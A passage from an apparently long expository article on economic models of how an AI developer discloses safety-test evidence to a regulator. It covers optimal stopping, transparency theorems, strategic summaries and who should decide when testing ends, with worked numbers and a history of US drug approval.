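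When the monthly cost rises as testing continues, the total cost is convex in duration, so for a given average duration, more uncertainty about how long testing will take raises the expected cost. In the running example, with stopping points of 0.04 and 0.9, testing takes 4.6 months on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 months. Suppose the total cost of testing for $t$ months were $0.004t^2$. A test that always lasted 4.6 months would cost 0.085, whereas the actual test costs 0.133 on average, so more than a third of the expected cost comes from uncertainty about when the test will end.

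A transparent developer may therefore care which stopping rule it uses to produce a given set of final posteriors. The Skorokhod embedding problem is the general problem of finding a rule for stopping a random process so that its final value has a given distribution. It has many solutions, and *Optimal Transport and Skorokhod Embedding* (Beiglböck, Cox and Huesmann, 2013) mentions a 2004 survey that classified 21 of them.

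The relevant solution is Root's, which stops testing when the combination of belief and date enters a set called a barrier. If the barrier contains a belief at some date, it contains that belief at every later date too, so a posterior that would stop testing in March would also stop it in June. Jan Obłój's survey, *The Skorokhod embedding problem and its offspring*, reports that Kiefer conjectured and Rost proved that this rule minimizes the variance of the stopping time. Cox and Wang (2011), in *Root's barrier*, explain that Rost's result also means the rule minimizes expected cost whenever cost is an increasing convex function of the stopping time.

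Beiglböck and colleagues base their proof on a path-swapping argument that Hobson had used informally. Suppose a stopping rule ends one test after a month, at a posterior of 0.5, but lets another test that reaches 0.5 after three months continue for two more. The tests then last one month and five months. The swap stops the slower test at three months and gives its two extra months of testing to the faster one.

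Both tests now last three months, instead of one being short and the other long, and the total is still six months. The final posteriors have the same distribution as before, because the evidence that follows a posterior of 0.5 doesn't depend on how long the test took to get there. If costs grow with the square of time, the total cost falls from 26 units to 18. A rule that can't be improved in this way must stop late tests at any posterior where it would stop early ones, as a barrier does.

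In the earlier example with final posteriors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, Root's rule stops whenever the posterior reaches 0.3 or 0.9, but stops at 0.5 only from a certain date onward. When κ is 1, Root's rule and the earlier two-stage rule both take 1.2 months on average, as the formula requires. The testing time varies less under Root's rule, so a developer with rising costs prefers it.

With only two possible final posteriors, such as 0.04 and 0.9, the developer has no choice about when to stop. Cox and Wang note that Root's barrier then reduces to stopping the first time the process reaches either value. If the developer kept testing after reaching 0.9, it would have to end at 0.9 every time to keep the average final posterior at 0.9, since neither permitted value is higher, and it couldn't guarantee that with real evidence.

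The result still holds even though the posterior, unlike ordinary Brownian motion, slows down as it approaches 0 or 1. Cox, Obłój and Touzi prove it in *The Root solution to the multi-marginal embedding problem* (2015) for one-dimensional martingale diffusions, a class of continuous random processes that never rise or fall on average given their past. The transparent posterior is one of these processes, and Urgun and Whitmeyer use this version of the result.

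Rising costs also affect which final posteriors the developer wants. Suppose a month of testing costs 0.02 for the first six months and 0.1 after that. From the seventh month on, the cost is constant, and the developer gives up on any model with a posterior below 0.22. Before then, it keeps testing at posteriors well below 0.22. The posterior at which it quits rises as the six months run out, so it abandons models at many different posteriors.

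In the first version of their paper, Urgun and Whitmeyer claimed that two final posteriors are best under any convex cost. Their proof compares only average durations, so it establishes the claim for a constant monthly cost but not for a rising one. The case for transparency doesn't depend on this claim, because Root's barrier can handle any number of final posteriors.

### The disclosure clock

With rising costs, a garbled policy might still have the advantage of a more predictable duration than transparency, although its average duration can't be lower. Urgun and Whitmeyer address this possibility by limiting how far public learning can get ahead.

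They do so with a disclosure clock, which measures how much full-transparency testing time would move beliefs as far as the public reports have. Under full transparency, the posterior's squared movement over a short interval is, on average, $\kappa^2 q^2(1-q)^2$ times the length of the interval. When reports move the regulator's posterior continuously, dividing its actual squared movement by this rate and adding up gives the reading on the clock:

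$$A_t = \int_0^t \frac{(dq_s)^2}{\kappa^2 q_s^2(1-q_s)^2}.$$

The division matters because moving the posterior by the same amount takes much more evidence at some beliefs than at others. When κ is 1, a typical day of full transparency moves a posterior of 0.5 by about 0.046 and a posterior of 0.9 by only 0.016. A movement of 0.046 therefore adds about a day to the clock at 0.5 and almost eight days at 0.9.

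Under full transparency, the regulator gets a month's worth of evidence from each month of testing. If the developer adds independent noise as large as the noise already in the evidence, the regulator learns half as fast, so six months of testing gives it only three months' worth of evidence. If the developer stays silent for a month, the regulator gets no new evidence during that month, but it catches up if the developer then releases the month's results.

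A reporting policy is clock-dominated if, at every date and however the tests turn out, the public has learned no more than full transparency could have produced by then ($A_t \le t$). The price argument already shows that, on average over all outcomes, the regulator's posteriors at any date are worth at most the testing time that has passed. Clock domination requires this limit to hold for every sequence of test results.

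Adding independent noise always meets the condition. But a developer facing a deadline might instead give a single pass-or-fail summary on the last day, which can violate the condition and serve the developer better than transparency.

### The theorem

Urgun and Whitmeyer's main result, Theorem 4.2 in the revised version, is that for any convex cost of delay, full transparency is among the best policies in the clock-dominated class. They prove this by taking an arbitrary policy from that class and improving it in two steps.

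The argument begins by timing the policy by the disclosure clock instead of the calendar. Plotted against this clock, the regulator's posterior moves just as it would under full transparency. Suppose testing ended after six months with the posterior at 0.9, and the clock read four months. A transparent developer could have produced the same movement of beliefs in four months. By clock domination, the clock never reads more than the calendar, so the change never lengthens the test, and the final posteriors have the same distribution as before.

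The shortened policy's stopping time may still depend on noise that the developer added under the original policy, which a transparent developer could imitate only by flipping coins. Root's barrier replaces this stopping rule with one that depends only on the belief and the date. The new rule produces the same distribution of final posteriors, and no other rule under transparency, even one that uses coin flips, does so at a lower expected cost.

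The developer therefore has the same chance of approval as before, and its expected cost is no higher. Since this argument works for any clock-dominated policy, no such policy can beat the best transparent one.

The proof preserves the whole distribution of final posteriors, so the result doesn't depend on the threshold being 0.9. It would also apply to a developer that valued several decisions differently, provided there were still only two states of the world. Urgun and Whitmeyer also extend the result to a regulator that can itself end testing.

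Like the drug company in Henry and Ottaviani's model, a transparent developer doesn't need to commit to its testing plan in advance. Urgun and Whitmeyer give a general argument for this in the first version of their paper. If the developer would rather switch plans after some run of results, it could have included the switch in its original plan and done better from the start, so the original plan wasn't the best available.

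### Slower evidence and more impatient developers

How far the developer pursues approval depends on its costs and the quality of its tests. Urgun and Whitmeyer show in Proposition 5.5 that if one developer's cost of delay exceeds another's by an increasing and convex amount, the developer with the higher cost settles for a lower chance of approval.

To raise its chance of approval from 41.2% to 53.5%, the developer has to lower its quitting belief from 0.22 to 0.04. This doesn't affect tests in which the belief reaches 0.9 before falling to 0.22. The others run longer, so the entire increase in the chance of approval comes from extra testing, and a developer whose losses rise more steeply with delay loses more from that testing.

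Proposition 5.6 shows that a higher signal-to-noise ratio κ leads the developer to hold out longer and win approval more often, because the posterior goes through the same movements in less time. When the monthly cost is constant, that cost and κ affect the quitting belief only through the ratio of the cost to $\kappa^2$, so doubling κ has the same effect on the belief as cutting the monthly cost to a quarter.

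For example, a developer that pays 0.1 a month and has a κ of 1 quits at 0.22. If κ rises to 2, it quits at 0.05, and its chance of approval rises from 41% to 53%. Testing takes 1.1 months on average instead of 2.3, even though the developer is more persistent.

The extra approvals include some unsafe models. The share of safe models that win approval rises from 74% to 95%, and the share of unsafe models that win approval rises from 8.2% to 10.6%. A regulator that pushed for better tests and let the developer decide when to stop would get faster decisions and fewer wrongly abandoned models, but slightly more false approvals.

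These comparisons also explain why a developer wouldn't add noise to make itself look more cautious or its tests look more demanding. Noise lowers κ, so the developer quits earlier and wins fewer approvals, while a posterior of 0.9 still means the same to the regulator.

### What changed in the revision

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, claimed that any garbling that concealed something was strictly worse than transparency, so any optimal policy had to be fully transparent. The revision claims only that transparency is among the best policies, and only within the clock-dominated class.

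Added noise does not always hurt the developer. Suppose a developer with a constant monthly cost withholds its results until its posterior reaches 0.04 or 0.9, then publishes all of them. It stops at the same moment as a transparent developer and wins the same approvals, so it does exactly as well, even though the regulator sees nothing for most of the testing period. Hiding or blurring results wastes testing time only if the regulator still lacks some of the relevant evidence when testing ends.

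The clock condition repairs a step in the original proof, which claimed that, at any given belief, garbling could never move the regulator's posterior faster than full transparency would. That step fails because a developer can save up a month of results and release them in a day, moving the posterior as far in that day as transparency would in a month. The revised version allows the developer to catch up in this way and rules out only policies that get ahead of the transparent schedule, so it assumes part of what the first version was meant to prove.

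Requiring clock domination makes little difference for a developer whose monthly cost is constant. Proposition 3.2 doesn't need that condition, so transparency is still at least as good as any garbling that Assumption 2.1 allows, whether by noise, silence or selective summaries. The condition matters when delay becomes more expensive over time, and most of all when approval is worth much less after a fixed date.

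## When a summary, a delay or silence serves the developer better

A fixed deadline can make a pass-or-fail summary better for the developer than full transparency. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove this with a counterexample that meets every assumption of their theorem except the clock condition.

### One bit at the deadline

In the counterexample, the prior is 0.5 and the approval threshold is just under 2/3. Delay doesn't reduce the value of approval until shortly after date one, when that value drops to almost nothing. The developer stays silent until date one, then discards everything except whether the evidence so far leans towards "safe".

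With a signal-to-noise ratio κ of about 0.86, two in three safe models and one in three unsafe models get a yes. A yes therefore raises the regulator's posterior probability that a model is safe to 2/3, and a no lowers it to 1/3. The regulator approves the half of all models that get a yes.

A transparent developer wins approval only if its own posterior reaches 2/3 in time. Write $b$ for the distance from the prior to the threshold in log-odds, and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function. By the reflection principle for Brownian motion, a safe model reaches the threshold by time $t$ with probability

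$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2 t/2 - b}{\kappa\sqrt t}\right) + e^{b}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\kappa^2 t/2 - b}{\kappa\sqrt t}\right).$$

The two terms cover models that are above the threshold at time $t$ and models that reached it earlier and fell back. An unsafe model's chance of having reached the threshold is smaller than a safe model's by a factor of $e^{b}$, here 2. By date one, 57% of safe models and 29% of unsafe ones have reached 2/3. That is about 43% overall, compared with 50% for the summary.

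The summary loses approval for the roughly 5% of models that reach 2/3 and then fall below 0.5 by date one. A transparent developer would have stopped at 2/3 and taken the approval. But the summary gains approval for the roughly 12% of models that lean towards safe at date one without ever having reached 2/3, because it pools them with stronger cases.

The same thing happens in the running example, with a threshold of 0.9 and κ equal to 1 per month. Suppose testing is free until a deadline and approval is worthless afterwards. The developer's best verdict passes every model whose posterior at the deadline is above a cutoff. The cutoff is set so that the models that pass have an average posterior of exactly 0.9.

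| Deadline | Approved under full transparency | Approved by a verdict at the deadline | Lowest posterior that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.2% | 5.4% | 0.86 |
| 4 months | 34.6% | 40.3% | 0.69 |
| 12 months | 52.5% | 54.9% | 0.15 |

A distant deadline leaves little to gain, because both policies approach the ceiling of 55.6%. When the deadline is very early, few models have strong enough evidence to make up for those with weaker evidence.

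The verdict at four months can still be better if the deadline is less strict. Suppose the developer could keep testing, but each month after the fourth cost it as much as approval is worth. A transparent developer would never test beyond the fifth month, so its payoff couldn't exceed its chance of reaching 0.9 by then, which is 39.7% and less than the payoff from the verdict.

### Why the verdict breaks the clock condition

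The four-month verdict moves the regulator's posterior from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.23. A transparent developer that tested until its posterior reached one of those values would take only 2.2 months on average, so the verdict satisfies the limit on average testing time. But about 14% of these transparent tests would last longer than four months. Because the verdict always arrives at four months, it sometimes comes before the transparent test would have ended, which violates clock domination.

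Suppose a developer's posterior is 0.7 the day before the deadline, and it knows that one more day of evidence will move it by only about 0.04. The next day it announces a pass, and the regulator's posterior jumps to 0.9. The regulator can't tell this model from one for which the developer's posterior is 0.98, although the developer has known for some time which of the two it has. Urgun and Whitmeyer describe this as recombining branches of the learning process that are no longer open to the developer.

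They also show that the problem doesn't depend on a sudden announcement. In their construction, the developer sends its one-bit answer through a noisy channel after date one, so the regulator's posterior moves continuously. Doubling the strength of the signal cuts the message's average duration to a quarter without changing where the posterior ends up. The amount of full-transparency testing needed to move beliefs as far stays the same, so a strong enough signal is always faster than the transparent schedule.

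The developer therefore gains only if it can both pool its evidence and release the summary quickly. If it had to release the summary no faster than the original evidence arrived, it would miss the deadline too often. Urgun and Whitmeyer call faster release "pathological", which seems too strong, since publishing one conclusion at the end of a study is ordinary practice. They also cite Escudé and Sinander's *Slow Persuasion* (2023), which requires information to accumulate gradually and characterizes when the sender gains from slowing down learning.

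### The verdict needs commitment

A transparent developer follows its testing plan even if it hasn't promised to, but a developer that plans to give its verdict at the deadline has reasons to abandon that plan before then.

Suppose the developer's private posterior is 0.93 after two of the four months. If it published its evidence now, the regulator would approve. If it waits for the verdict, there is a 4% chance that the remaining evidence will lower the posterior below the cutoff of 0.69. A developer free to change its mind would therefore publish. But if developers with strong early evidence did this whenever they could, fewer strong cases would remain at the deadline, and a pass would no longer justify a posterior of 0.9.

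At the deadline, a developer at 0.6 faces the opposite temptation, to announce a pass. The regulator has to know both the cutoff and that the developer will respect it. An outside evaluator that keeps the data and publishes only the verdict could solve both problems, though the regulator might reasonably ask it for the data.

### When the developer learns in private

In the models of Brocas and Carrillo and of Henry and Ottaviani, everyone sees the evidence as the developer produces it. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) considers a sender that privately receives one result per period and commits in advance to a rule for disclosing what it has learned. The results arrive at no cost, regardless of what the sender discloses. The paper's main example is a government that learns about a vaccine during a pandemic and wants people to take it early.

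Their two-period example applies to a developer and a regulator. The prior is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.72. The first test is correct three times out of four, and the second four times out of five. Approval in the second period is worth a fraction $w$ of approval in the first. The table compares four policies.

| Policy | Approved in period 1 | Approved in period 2 | Payoff, $w=0.6$ | Payoff, $w=0.8$ | Payoff, $w=1$ |
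|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every result | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Persuade as often as possible at once | 53.2% | 0% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Persuade partly now, partly later | 33.1% | 29.1% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Stay silent, then give a verdict | 0% | 63.7% | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

A good first result gives a posterior of 0.75, slightly more than the regulator needs. Publishing the first result, good or bad, wins approval half the time. The developer can use the small excess to get a few models with bad first results approved too, which raises the approval rate to 53.2%. The second period adds no approvals, because a bad result followed by a good one gives a posterior of only 0.57, which is too low for approval.

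The developer makes better use of the evidence by staying silent. After two tests, models with two good results have a posterior of 0.92. The developer can pool them with every model that had a bad result followed by a good one (0.57) and with 78% of those that had a good result followed by a bad one (0.43). The pool's average posterior is exactly 0.72, and the regulator approves 63.7% of all models.

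Silence is best when $w$ is above 0.955, and persuading as often as possible at once is best when it is below 0.691. In between, the developer does best to win some approvals early and hold back the rest of its good results. (The paper prints 0.618 as the lower cutoff and 25/58 as the share approved early under the mixed policy. Its own parameters give 0.691 and 33.1%.)

A more informative second test does not always make waiting more attractive. If the test were worthless, the developer would gain nothing by waiting for it. If it revealed the truth, the developer could persuade the regulator 53.2% of the time at once and still win approval another 16.3% of the time later, and no policy could achieve a higher total. Arieli and colleagues find that silence or partial disclosure can be the developer's best choice only when the second test is between these extremes.

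The greedy policy, which persuades as often as possible in each period, is almost the same as full transparency when beliefs move in small steps. Suppose the developer's posterior follows a random walk on a fixed grid, moving up or down one place after each result. Below the threshold, the developer has no strong results to pool with weak ones. It can reveal everything until the posterior is one step away from the threshold, and blur the last result only if a good one would carry the posterior past the threshold.

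An earlier version of the paper (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the greedy policy is optimal if approval one period later is worth at most $1/D$ as much as approval now. Here $D$ is the largest factor by which one bad result can multiply the developer's distance from the threshold.

In the earlier example, safe models pass three times out of four and unsafe ones once out of four, and the grid includes 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A failure at 0.75 increases the distance to the threshold from 0.15 to 0.4, so $1/D$ is 0.375. The developer would have to lose more than 60% of the value of approval with each additional test, and few developers are that impatient if a test takes a week.

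The condition is sufficient, but a more patient developer may still do best with the greedy policy. Arieli and colleagues called whether it does a major open problem for a developer that starts with no private information. They found that the greedy policy can fail if the developer starts with some private information, the grid is fine enough and approval one period later keeps more than about 71% of its value. In their proof, some models are certain to be good and the rest are two steps below the threshold. The greedy developer uses its certain cases at once. It would do better to wait a period and pool them with models that had moved one step closer, since each certain case could then help get more of the others approved.

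### When the regulator can act at any time

A regulator that can decide at any time needs a reason to wait, and the promise of future evidence gives it one. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) study a decision-maker who can take one irreversible action at any time. The action's value depends on public news, which arrives continuously, and on a hidden fact that another party can test. The tests are free and immediate, and can be as precise or vague as the tester likes. One application is the US Food and Drug Administration's decision whether to recall a drug already on the market.

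Suppose an AI model is already deployed and has 12 months left before the developer replaces it. Each month it stays in use is worth 1 to the regulator if it is safe and −9 if it is unsafe. New information has lowered the posterior probability that the model is safe to 0.85, so keeping it in use loses 0.5 a month on average, and the regulator would withdraw it today.

Now the developer promises a decisive test later. The regulator loses 0.5 a month while it waits, but after the test it keeps the model only if it is safe, for an average gain of 0.85 a month. The regulator is willing to wait up to about seven and a half months. The developer says nothing during that time, which doesn't make the regulator more suspicious because silence was part of the plan.

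With these simple payoffs, the developer would do just as well by running the best one-shot test today, which would keep the model in use 94.4% of the time. In Orlov and colleagues' model, where public news changes the stakes over time, a sender who wants the decision-maker to wait and can commit to a disclosure policy does best by delaying full disclosure.

The promise may not be credible. A developer that wants to keep its AI model in use whether or not it is safe would rather run a lenient test than a decisive one when the date arrives. If the regulator foresees this, it won't wait. The developer then has to release a little information each time the regulator is about to act, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". If the developer would itself want an unsafe model withdrawn once the risk became large enough, it can credibly promise a decisive test at that point. Firms can also commit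 themselves by delegating trials to outside research organizations. Orlov and colleagues predict that these trials are more informative than in-house ones but come later.

A developer seeking approval instead wants the regulator to act sooner. For this case, Orlov and colleagues find an equilibrium in which a sender who can't commit reveals everything immediately. This is essentially the only equilibrium when the public news doesn't yet justify acting even in the good state.

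If tests in the running example are free and immediate, a regulator at 0.9 can credibly hold out for the truth, which it couldn't do in the one-shot theory. It expects the developer to reveal more a moment later and loses nothing by waiting. A one-in-nine test therefore wouldn't win approval, so the developer reveals the truth and gets approval 50% of the time instead of 55.6%.

Being able to test can even leave the developer worse off than if no tests existed. A regulator whose posterior is already slightly above the threshold would approve at once if it expected no more evidence. But it may wait if it knows that the developer can produce more and won't be able to resist doing so.

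A coarse summary would work again if the sender could commit to both the message and the silence after it. Orlov and colleagues show this in a special case in which the bad project is worthless and the sender gains from launching it anyway. Once public conditions would justify launching a good project, the best plan is to send a single message at the start and then stay silent permanently. The message moves the posterior either to zero or to the point at which the decision-maker is just willing to act. This part of their analysis depends heavily on tests being instant and free. If decisive evidence takes months to produce, a regulator that holds out for it has to wait those months too.

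### When waiting costs the regulator something

The developer's best one-shot test leaves the regulator with an average payoff of zero. If reviewing evidence reduces the regulator's payoff at all, the regulator does better by refusing on the first day than by going through a process that always ends at 0.9 or below.

Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) model this difficulty in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*. Producing information takes time, and every moment of it lowers both sides' payoffs. Neither side can commit to future actions, and the receiver can end the process at any point by making a decision. The sender chooses what kind of evidence to look for, and it arrives as occasional pieces of good or bad news.

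In one equilibrium, persuasion fails completely. The receiver expects too little information to justify listening, so it decides immediately. A sender facing such a receiver has one last chance to persuade. Its best test then provides too little information to be worth waiting for, so the receiver's expectation is correct.

The receiver's optimism about future evidence can also be correct. If it expects the sender to keep producing useful evidence, it waits through a pause instead of making the decision the sender wants, so the sender gains nothing by pausing and has to continue. Che and colleagues find that as the cost of information falls towards zero, there are equilibria close to the sender's best one-shot test, equilibria close to full revelation, and everything in between. Knowing the costs and payoffs isn't enough to predict which one the two sides will reach.

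How the sender gathers evidence depends on how close it is to persuading the receiver. When the receiver is nearly persuaded, the sender looks for conclusive bad news, and the receiver grows more confident as long as none appears. If the receiver is about to give up, the sender instead takes a chance on rare good news, even though the receiver loses confidence while none arrives. A developer in the second position might run a demonstration that most models would fail, because routine passes would take too long to change the regulator's mind.

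The case for transparency is stronger if the developer can commit to its disclosure policy while the regulator remains free to choose when to stop. Urgun and Whitmeyer study this case with a constant waiting cost for the regulator. Their result requires a stricter version of clock domination, under which the developer may go silent but may never release withheld evidence faster than new evidence would arrive. Any equilibrium that meets this condition has a transparent counterpart, in which the developer reveals everything at full speed and then stops for good. The regulator reaches the same posteriors with the same probabilities but avoids the extra waiting that garbling caused, and the developer is at least as well off.

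### Attitudes to timing risk

A developer with a convex cost of delay prefers a predictable process, but discounting can reverse this preference. If approval loses a fixed percentage of its value each month, the gain from getting it two months early is larger than the loss from getting it two months late. The developer in Arieli and colleagues' model discounts in this way, so their results and the transparency theorem differ in the developer's time preferences as well as in the size of the steps.

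In *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2026) study a setting where the sender can commit to a disclosure policy and the receiver chooses when to stop. The sender can produce any evidence at any time, and both sides may care about the action, the truth and the date in almost any way. The sender's best policy depends on its attitude to timing risk. If it likes timing risk, it gives the receiver only a recommendation of when to act and what to do. If it dislikes timing risk, it releases informative interim messages before the receiver makes any decision.

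In their two-state application, some of these interim messages are inconclusive "plot twists", which move the receiver's belief back and forth while keeping the receiver indifferent between deciding and waiting. A developer could therefore benefit from publishing a stream of results that keeps the regulator in suspense. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's theorem, the regulator loses nothing by waiting, so the developer doesn't need suspense to keep it waiting.

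Koh and colleagues also draw on a separate 2026 paper showing that, in their framework, the sender can achieve its best outcome without committing to future disclosures. The result doesn't hold in every setting. In *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the sender privately knows how much a project would pay if it succeeded, and wants someone else to work on it for neither too short nor too long a time. The sender needs commitment to carry out its best policy if the worker would otherwise stop too early, but not if the worker would otherwise continue too long.

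Chen and Liu find that when both sides are equally patient, the best policy discloses information at most twice. It may disclose bad news early, so that hearing none encourages the worker to continue, and good news later, so that hearing none encourages the worker to stop. If the worker is impatient enough, the early disclosure may become gradual over some interval. The choice between the two patterns depends on which side is more sensitive to timing risk at that point.

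### Conditions for disclosure, delay and summaries

The table restates these results in the developer's terms. Several models differ in more than one assumption, so a real case that only partly matches a row may not share its result.

| Conditions | What the developer does | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Each month of testing costs the same, and the regulator waits for free | Full transparency is among its best policies | Urgun and Whitmeyer |
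| Later months cost more, and public learning can't get ahead of the transparent schedule | Full transparency is among its best policies | Urgun and Whitmeyer |
| Approval loses nearly all its value after a fixed date, and the developer can commit to a verdict | Silence, then a coarse summary at the deadline, can beat transparency | Urgun and Whitmeyer |
| The developer learns privately in small steps and is very impatient | Nearly full transparency until approval | Arieli and colleagues |
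| The developer learns privately in large steps and loses little by waiting | Silence or partial disclosure first, then a pooled verdict | Arieli and colleagues |
| The developer wants to postpone a decision, such as a recall, and can commit | Silence, then full disclosure | Orlov and colleagues |
| The developer wants an early decision and has free, instant tests, but can't commit to silence | Immediate full disclosure, even where a coarse summary would serve it better | Orlov and colleagues |
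| Information costs both sides something, and neither can commit | Anything from no persuasion to nearly full revelation, when costs are small | Che and colleagues |
| The regulator chooses when to stop, and the developer dislikes timing risk | Informative interim reports before any decision | Koh and colleagues |
| The regulator chooses when to stop, and the developer likes timing risk | A bare recommendation, with no interim reports | Koh and colleagues |

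## What the regulator gains, and who should decide when testing ends

Full transparency can be the developer's best policy and still give the regulator no benefit. Urgun and Whitmeyer's theorem ranks reporting policies only by the developer's payoff. A regulator that sees every result can still approve too many unsafe models, because the developer decides when testing ends.

### What a transparent developer leaves the regulator

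In the running example, the developer stops testing as soon as the posterior reaches 0.9, where approval gives the regulator an expected payoff of 0. The regulator's average payoff is therefore 0, as it is with the best one-shot test, regardless of the developer's costs or the quality of its tests.

Suppose again that κ is 1 per month and each month of testing lowers the developer's payoff by 0.02. The developer gets approval for 53.5% of all models, with safe models making up 48.15% and unsafe models 5.35%. Each unsafe approval counts nine times as much as a safe one, so the regulator's losses exactly cancel its gains.

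### Holding out for 0.97

Now suppose the regulator commits, before testing starts, to approve once the posterior reaches 0.97 and not before. Its approval standard, the posterior at which it actually approves, is then 0.97, while its approval threshold is still 0.9.

The developer now needs stronger evidence to win approval, so it quits a little earlier when results are bad. The formulas from the earlier sections give the belief at which it is best for the developer to quit, along with both sides' payoffs. False approvals are measured as a share of all models.

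| Monthly cost | Standard | Quitting belief | Chance of approval | False approvals | Regulator's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.040 | 53.5% | 5.3% | 0 | 0.443 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.046 | 49.1% | 1.5% | 0.344 | 0.371 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 41.2% | 4.1% | 0 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 27.3% | 0.8% | 0.191 | 0.057 |

When testing is cheap, the stricter standard only slightly lowers the share of safe models that win approval, from 96.3% to 95.3%, while the share of unsafe models that win approval falls from 10.7% to 2.9%. Average testing time rises from 4.6 to 6.0 months. The regulator gains almost five times what the developer loses.

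When testing is expensive, the developer abandons many more safe models. At a testing cost of 0.1 a month, the share of safe models that win approval falls from 74% to 53%. The regulator is still better off, because it forgoes a gain of only 1 when it refuses a safe model.

The 0.97 standard is only an illustration. If the regulator loses nothing by waiting and testing costs the developer 0.02 a month, the best fixed standard is about 0.9995. It is worth 0.466 to the regulator, and testing takes almost ten months on average. If testing costs 0.1 a month instead, the best fixed standard is close to 0.97, and the developer wouldn't start testing if the standard were above about 0.994.

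As in the one-shot setting, the regulator needs commitment to avoid being too lenient, because it would rather approve a model at a posterior of 0.93 than refuse it. Here it also needs commitment to avoid being too demanding, because if the posterior reaches 0.97 and the developer would keep testing on request, the regulator would rather ask for more tests.

### Three ways to divide the decision

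Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements that differ in which of these temptations the regulator can act on. In all of them the developer pays for the research, publishes the results and can quit at any time. Both sides discount the future, so delaying a good approval leaves the regulator worse off.

Under "informer authority", the developer may apply only once, and the regulator must answer yes or no. The developer applies when the posterior reaches the threshold. The running example has used this arrangement so far.

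Under "no commitment", the regulator can ask for more evidence but can't promise to approve at any particular point. At 0.9, approval is worth nothing to the regulator, so it loses nothing by waiting and asks for more evidence. It keeps asking until approval is valuable enough that it would lose more by waiting than it expects to gain from further evidence. The developer foresees this higher standard and quits sooner.

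Under "evaluator commitment", the regulator announces a standard before research starts. Henry and Ottaviani show that it chooses a lower standard than it would apply without commitment. A small reduction from that level barely hurts the regulator, since the original standard was its best choice given when the developer quits. The reduction also leads the developer to keep testing through worse results, which is a larger gain for the regulator because it pays nothing for the tests.

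| Arrangement | Approval standard | Developer quits | Period in US drug regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | Lowest, at the threshold | Latest | Before 1938 |
| Evaluator commitment | In between | In between | After 1962 |
| No commitment | Highest | Earliest | 1938 to 1962 |

Without discounting, the no-commitment arrangement leads to no testing. In the running example, the regulator loses nothing by waiting, and as long as the developer's quitting belief is below 0.9, a higher standard always gives the regulator a higher payoff. The regulator would therefore never approve. The developer would foresee this and not test, and both would get 0. With a binding promise to approve at 0.97, the developer gets 0.371 and the regulator gets 0.344.

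The no-commitment result also requires that the developer can't pause testing. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the developer must either continue testing or abandon the project, so a regulator that withholds approval forces it to continue. Che and colleagues point out that if the developer could pause without abandoning the project, the same model would have many equilibria with very different amounts of persuasion.

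### How US drug regulation changed hands

Henry and Ottaviani match each arrangement to a period in the history of US drug approval. In 1905 the American Medical Association set up a council to check what medicines contained, and the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 introduced federal penalties for adulterating or mislabeling them. Companies could take a drug to market whenever they liked. The council could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't demand more research, and doctors and patients decided whether to use it based on the available evidence.

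In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress required companies to submit safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a drug. The agency gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence if the first submission didn't satisfy it. Thalidomide, a drug that caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada, led Congress to amend the law in 1962 to let the FDA set standards for each stage of testing. Henry and Ottaviani interpret this as the FDA committing to a standard before research starts.

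In the model, the 1962 change helped both sides. The regulator could have committed to the standard it was already applying, so being able to commit could not make it worse off, and the lower standard it prefers also helps the company. The 1938 change is harder to judge, since it made approval more demanding but also led companies to abandon more good drugs.

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an agency may count the cost of trials as well as the benefit to patients. When companies have a strong incentive to test, it may then set a stricter standard than it would without commitment, to discourage trials that aren't worth their cost, and it may block unpromising research altogether. The FDA can block research before human trials begin. According to figures cited in their paper, it put 8.9% of 1,410 applications on hold in 2013 and later authorized about half of those.

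### When developer control gives the higher total

Henry and Ottaviani find that leaving control with the developer is socially optimal when research is costly enough. Their benchmark is a planner who controls both testing and approval and maximizes the sum of the developer's and regulator's payoffs.

If research were free and nobody discounted the future, the planner would want to learn whether each model is safe, and a regulator able to commit would do so. Under developer control, one in nine unsafe models would get through. Costly research changes this comparison in two ways.

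The developer gives up too early under every arrangement because it ignores what the regulator would gain from an eventual approval. With an approval standard of 0.97 and a monthly cost of 0.02, it quits when the probability that the model is safe falls to 0.046, whereas a planner facing the same standard would continue until about 0.026. A stricter standard makes the developer quit earlier, so safe models are abandoned most often under no commitment and least often under developer control.

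Second, the planner counts the developer's gain from approval and its testing costs, so it wants approval sooner. In the running example, the two sides together gain 2 from approving a safe model and lose 8 from approving an unsafe one, so the planner's threshold is 0.8. As research becomes more expensive, the planner's chosen standard falls towards 0.8. Once that standard drops below 0.9, even developer control is too strict by this measure, and giving the regulator more power makes the outcome worse. Heavy discounting has the same effect, and if both sides discount heavily enough, Henry and Ottaviani's result favors developer control at any research cost.

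In the running example, which has no discounting, the result applies only over a narrow range. At 0.1 a month, the two payoffs add up to 0.248 under a standard of 0.97 and 0.184 under developer control. At 0.2 a month, the regulator's best fixed standard is about 0.924, and the totals are almost equal, at 0.035 under that standard and 0.033 under developer control. At 0.25 a month, developer control is slightly ahead, but above 0.28 the developer doesn't test at all.

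The case for developer control depends on how large the developer's profit is compared with the harm from a false approval. If the regulator's loss from a false approval were 99 instead of 9, the regulator's threshold would be 0.99 and the planner's 0.98, so the planner would have little reason to overrule the regulator. The benchmark also gives profit the same weight as harm to the public. That may be sensible for a drug that helps some patients and not others, but an agency responsible for preventing serious accidents has no obvious reason to accept it.

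### A standard that falls after bad results

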